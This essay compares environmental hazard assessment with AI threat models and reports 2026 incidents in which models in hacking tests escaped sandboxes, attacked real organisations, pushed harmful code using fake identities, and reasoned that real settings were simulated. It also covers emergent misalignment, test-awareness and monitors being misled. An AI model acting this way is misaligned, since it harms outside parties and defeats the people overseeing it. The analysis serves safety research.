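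But Turing and Good named an outcome without describing the routes to it. Like "harm to beneficial insects by any route", "machines take control" is too broad an entry to guide the choice of safeguards. A filter that blocks recipes for nerve agents does not stop a model from corrupting the training data of its successor. The critics are largely right that people have known about the gravest outcomes for decades. Ignorance of the pathways matters more, because engineers design tests and safeguards for particular pathways.

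The critics also object that unknown unknowns can justify any policy. A campaigner might cite unlisted dangers as a reason to halt AI development. An opponent could reply that a world without advanced AI might face some unlisted disaster that AI would have prevented. Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone might make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace of development. As with CFCs and ammonia, unlisted harm is a reason to choose one policy over another only if there is a reason to think the harm would be more likely or worse under the other.

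Quantified threat models can be misused in a similar way. If a company adds up the expected harm from three threat models and reports a low total, a minister may think the total covers AI in general. Anthropic guards against this better than Britain's advisers on genetically modified crops did, because it includes a separate term for harm outside its eight pathways. However, it then calls that term low on the basis that it has looked for such harm.

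## Were AI's surprises unforeseen, and what limits the harm from the next ones?

We can judge how much the companies' lists leave out partly by looking at what has already surprised them. In the environmental histories, the important questions were whether anyone had thought of the outcome beforehand and whether a warning reached the decision-makers. AI researchers have recorded a few surprises in enough detail to answer both questions.

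### Flawed code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 short programming exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised dictators, gave dangerous advice, or recommended that AI rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class on security, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it.

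Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence of ignorance than most of the environmental histories offer, because the researchers did not know how the experiment had turned out.

Hostile AI was already a recognized danger, but nobody seems to have listed this route to it, much as regulators had listed harm to beneficial insects but missed the lacewings. Researchers have since made some progress in explaining the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the extra training partly predicts how aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards.

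### Test runs that reached real organisations

The surprises of 2026 happened outside the laboratory. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. Testers had set each model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and the models got into real organisations' systems.

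Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from several points, changing the evidence about whether the environment was real. Clearer signs that it was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuing a task and *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

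Anthropic had reported milder forms of both in earlier models, and says the incidents are not a new kind of misalignment. But it had not anticipated them in its pre-release testing. No test had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was simulated or real.

Anthropic also had internal warnings. One of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but the company found it only in August. Its first search had missed a set of records, which staff came across while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. For about seven months, Anthropic therefore had evidence in its files that a model could do this without realizing it, which is institutional ignorance.

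Anthropic did have a weaker warning when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5. It had trained one of them with exercises that reward a model for giving up on an impossible task. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because staff found it more usable, and now thinks this was a mistake. It had treated a difference too small to be sure of as no difference. Concluding from the whale surveys that a population was stable would be a similar error, because those surveys could miss the loss of half the whales.

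The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted harmful code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

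AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. This public warning came four days before the actions in AISI's test, which took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had little time to redesign its testing programme, but it had enough time to suspend testing.

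AISI and Anthropic describe the behaviour at different levels of detail, so AISI can call it "new" without contradicting Anthropic. People had discussed deceptive AI for decades, but AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive members of the public without being prompted.

### A welcome surprise

After the incidents, Anthropic measured biased reasoning across its models and found that it had declined, although nobody had been tracking it. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, most of its older models averaged between 4.5 and 6, while the two newest averaged about 1.7. Anthropic thinks changes to its training were responsible. If so, training in one area improved conduct in another, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

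The scores come from only 60 simulated runs of each model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have had better training or, less reassuringly, may have recognised that they were being tested.

### Known outcomes in unexpected settings

Emergent misalignment had to be added to the list of routes to harm, but the test incidents mostly involved behaviour already on the list, in conditions that nobody had tried. Companies can search for such conditions systematically. Suppose a company lists 20 conditions that might affect a model's conduct, such as an impossible task or an open internet connection. Testing each alone takes 20 experiments, testing every pair takes 190, and testing every set of three takes 1,140. The test Anthropic had not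 run combined two conditions, so testing every pair would have included it if both had been on the company's list. Automated testing makes such a search practical, and Anthropic has since added such scenarios to its routine tests.

The simpler step AISI needed was to reconsider an old permission. If a rule had made permissions lapse whenever a more capable model arrived, AISI would have had to decide again whether to grant it, and no one would have needed to foresee the outcome.

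### Can monitoring catch the next one?

Incident reports have already led companies to look for more incidents. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed its first three cases and urged other developers to search their records. It later searched about 481 million of its own transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further case as serious. As with the frozen breast milk in Stockholm, people could use stored material to investigate a question that nobody had thought of when it was stored.

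Reports can also come late. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, but the authorities did not hear of it until September.

AISI discovered its own incident when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The alarm wasn't designed to detect a misbehaving model. Similarly, the vulture counts were a general record that showed something was wrong before anyone knew what it was.

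More specialised monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI has such a monitor, but it wasn't running when OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face in July. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. In another of the four incidents, the monitor caught the problem only because the model had written that it was causing harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning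 and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

Lindsey adds in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. His team at Anthropic is therefore developing tools that read a model's internal activity directly, though he says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

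Such tools have had some success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's tests. When researchers found the internal activity associated with recognising a test and partly suppressed it, the rate rose to about 8%. But they already suspected this problem, so this was targeted monitoring rather than a search for unnamed dangers.

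### Pauses, staged release and recall

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it tested its repairs, and resumed on 1 October. It abandoned the run involved and planned a new one.

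OpenAI has since built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). If someone had given that order as soon as they saw the September alert, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours. A faster shutdown would have made much less difference at AISI, where the unsanctioned actions went unnoticed for up to three days before the alarm and staff ended all the runs within an hour of it.

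Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, the model published harmful code that was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it.

Companies can limit such damage by releasing a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Suppose again that a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A company that allows 100,000 conversations a day for a week has about a 50% chance of seeing it, and on average less than one person is harmed. But a limited release won't reveal harms that appear only when millions of people use a model, and it would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, which happened during training and testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out safeguards for research and internal use as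 well as for release.

Once a company publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't withdraw the model as it could one that runs only on its own computers, because anyone with a copy can keep running it and pass it on. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) warned early that stopping a model's capabilities from spreading is difficult. Publishing weights is harder to reverse than releasing CFCs, which eventually break down and can't be copied. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data before they publish, but UK AISI found in October that this safeguard is effective in protein-design models but may not survive further training by users.

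Published weights have an advantage when something goes wrong, because any researcher can study the model. Henry reports that METR could not question the main model in the July break-in, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. But a developer can give outside investigators access without publishing the weights, which keeps its ability to switch the model off.

### Would more kinds of AI be safer?

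A hospital or bank that can switch to another supplier's model can more easily stop using a faulty one, but this helps less if the replacement has the same fault. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

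Models from a single company can also differ a great deal. These are some of Anthropic's results from two simulated tests.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

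Sonnet 5 did best in the first test and Mythos 5.1 in the second, so a buyer who wants a safer substitute has to know which fault to avoid. A model from a different company may have the same fault.

The shared flaw may also lie outside the models. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments built by the same outside partner, so using four different models gave no protection. Monitors create a similar problem. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that developers often build monitors from their own models. A monitor that shares a model's weaknesses may accept the same bad arguments.

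More developers also mean more places where something can go wrong. If each has an independent 2% chance a year of a serious escape, the chance of at least one is about 10% with five developers and 33% with twenty. If a single escape could cause all the damage, as with an organism that spreads, extra developers make the world less safe. They also make a joint pause harder to arrange. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of such a pause, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that getting competitors to agree may be difficult.

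Governments can get some of the benefit of diversity by supporting several independent evaluators instead of more developers. METR's review, for example, led Anthropic to find its fourth incident. Evaluators also pose risks, as AISI's experience shows, but they can do much of their work without an open internet connection.

### Where the environmental comparison fails

CFCs were in use for 44 years before the first warning. The models in Anthropic's incidents did their damage in runs of 10 to 34 hours, and developers replace their models within months. A long record of one model's behaviour is therefore less useful than a long record of ozone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes the related argument that AI may not match the rigour of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

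CFCs also behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, whereas a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Testers rarely know how many runs to discount for this reason. If they see no misconduct in 3,000 runs, the true rate should be below about 0.1%, by the rule of three. But if the model recognised nine-tenths of the runs as tests and behaved well because of that, only 300 runs are informative, and the rate could be as high as 1%.

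Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, but in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, models were more likely to do harm when they described the situation as fake in their reasoning. Those exercises might therefore exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. They might also understate it, because the original incidents show that a model can conclude that a situation is fake when it is real.

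In another respect, AI researchers are better placed than atmospheric chemists because they can repeat part of a model's training with changes, whereas the chemists could not rerun the ozone layer's history. Anthropic resumed Mythos 5's training from a midway point with more exercises in respecting limits. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the version of Mythos 5 the company had chosen.
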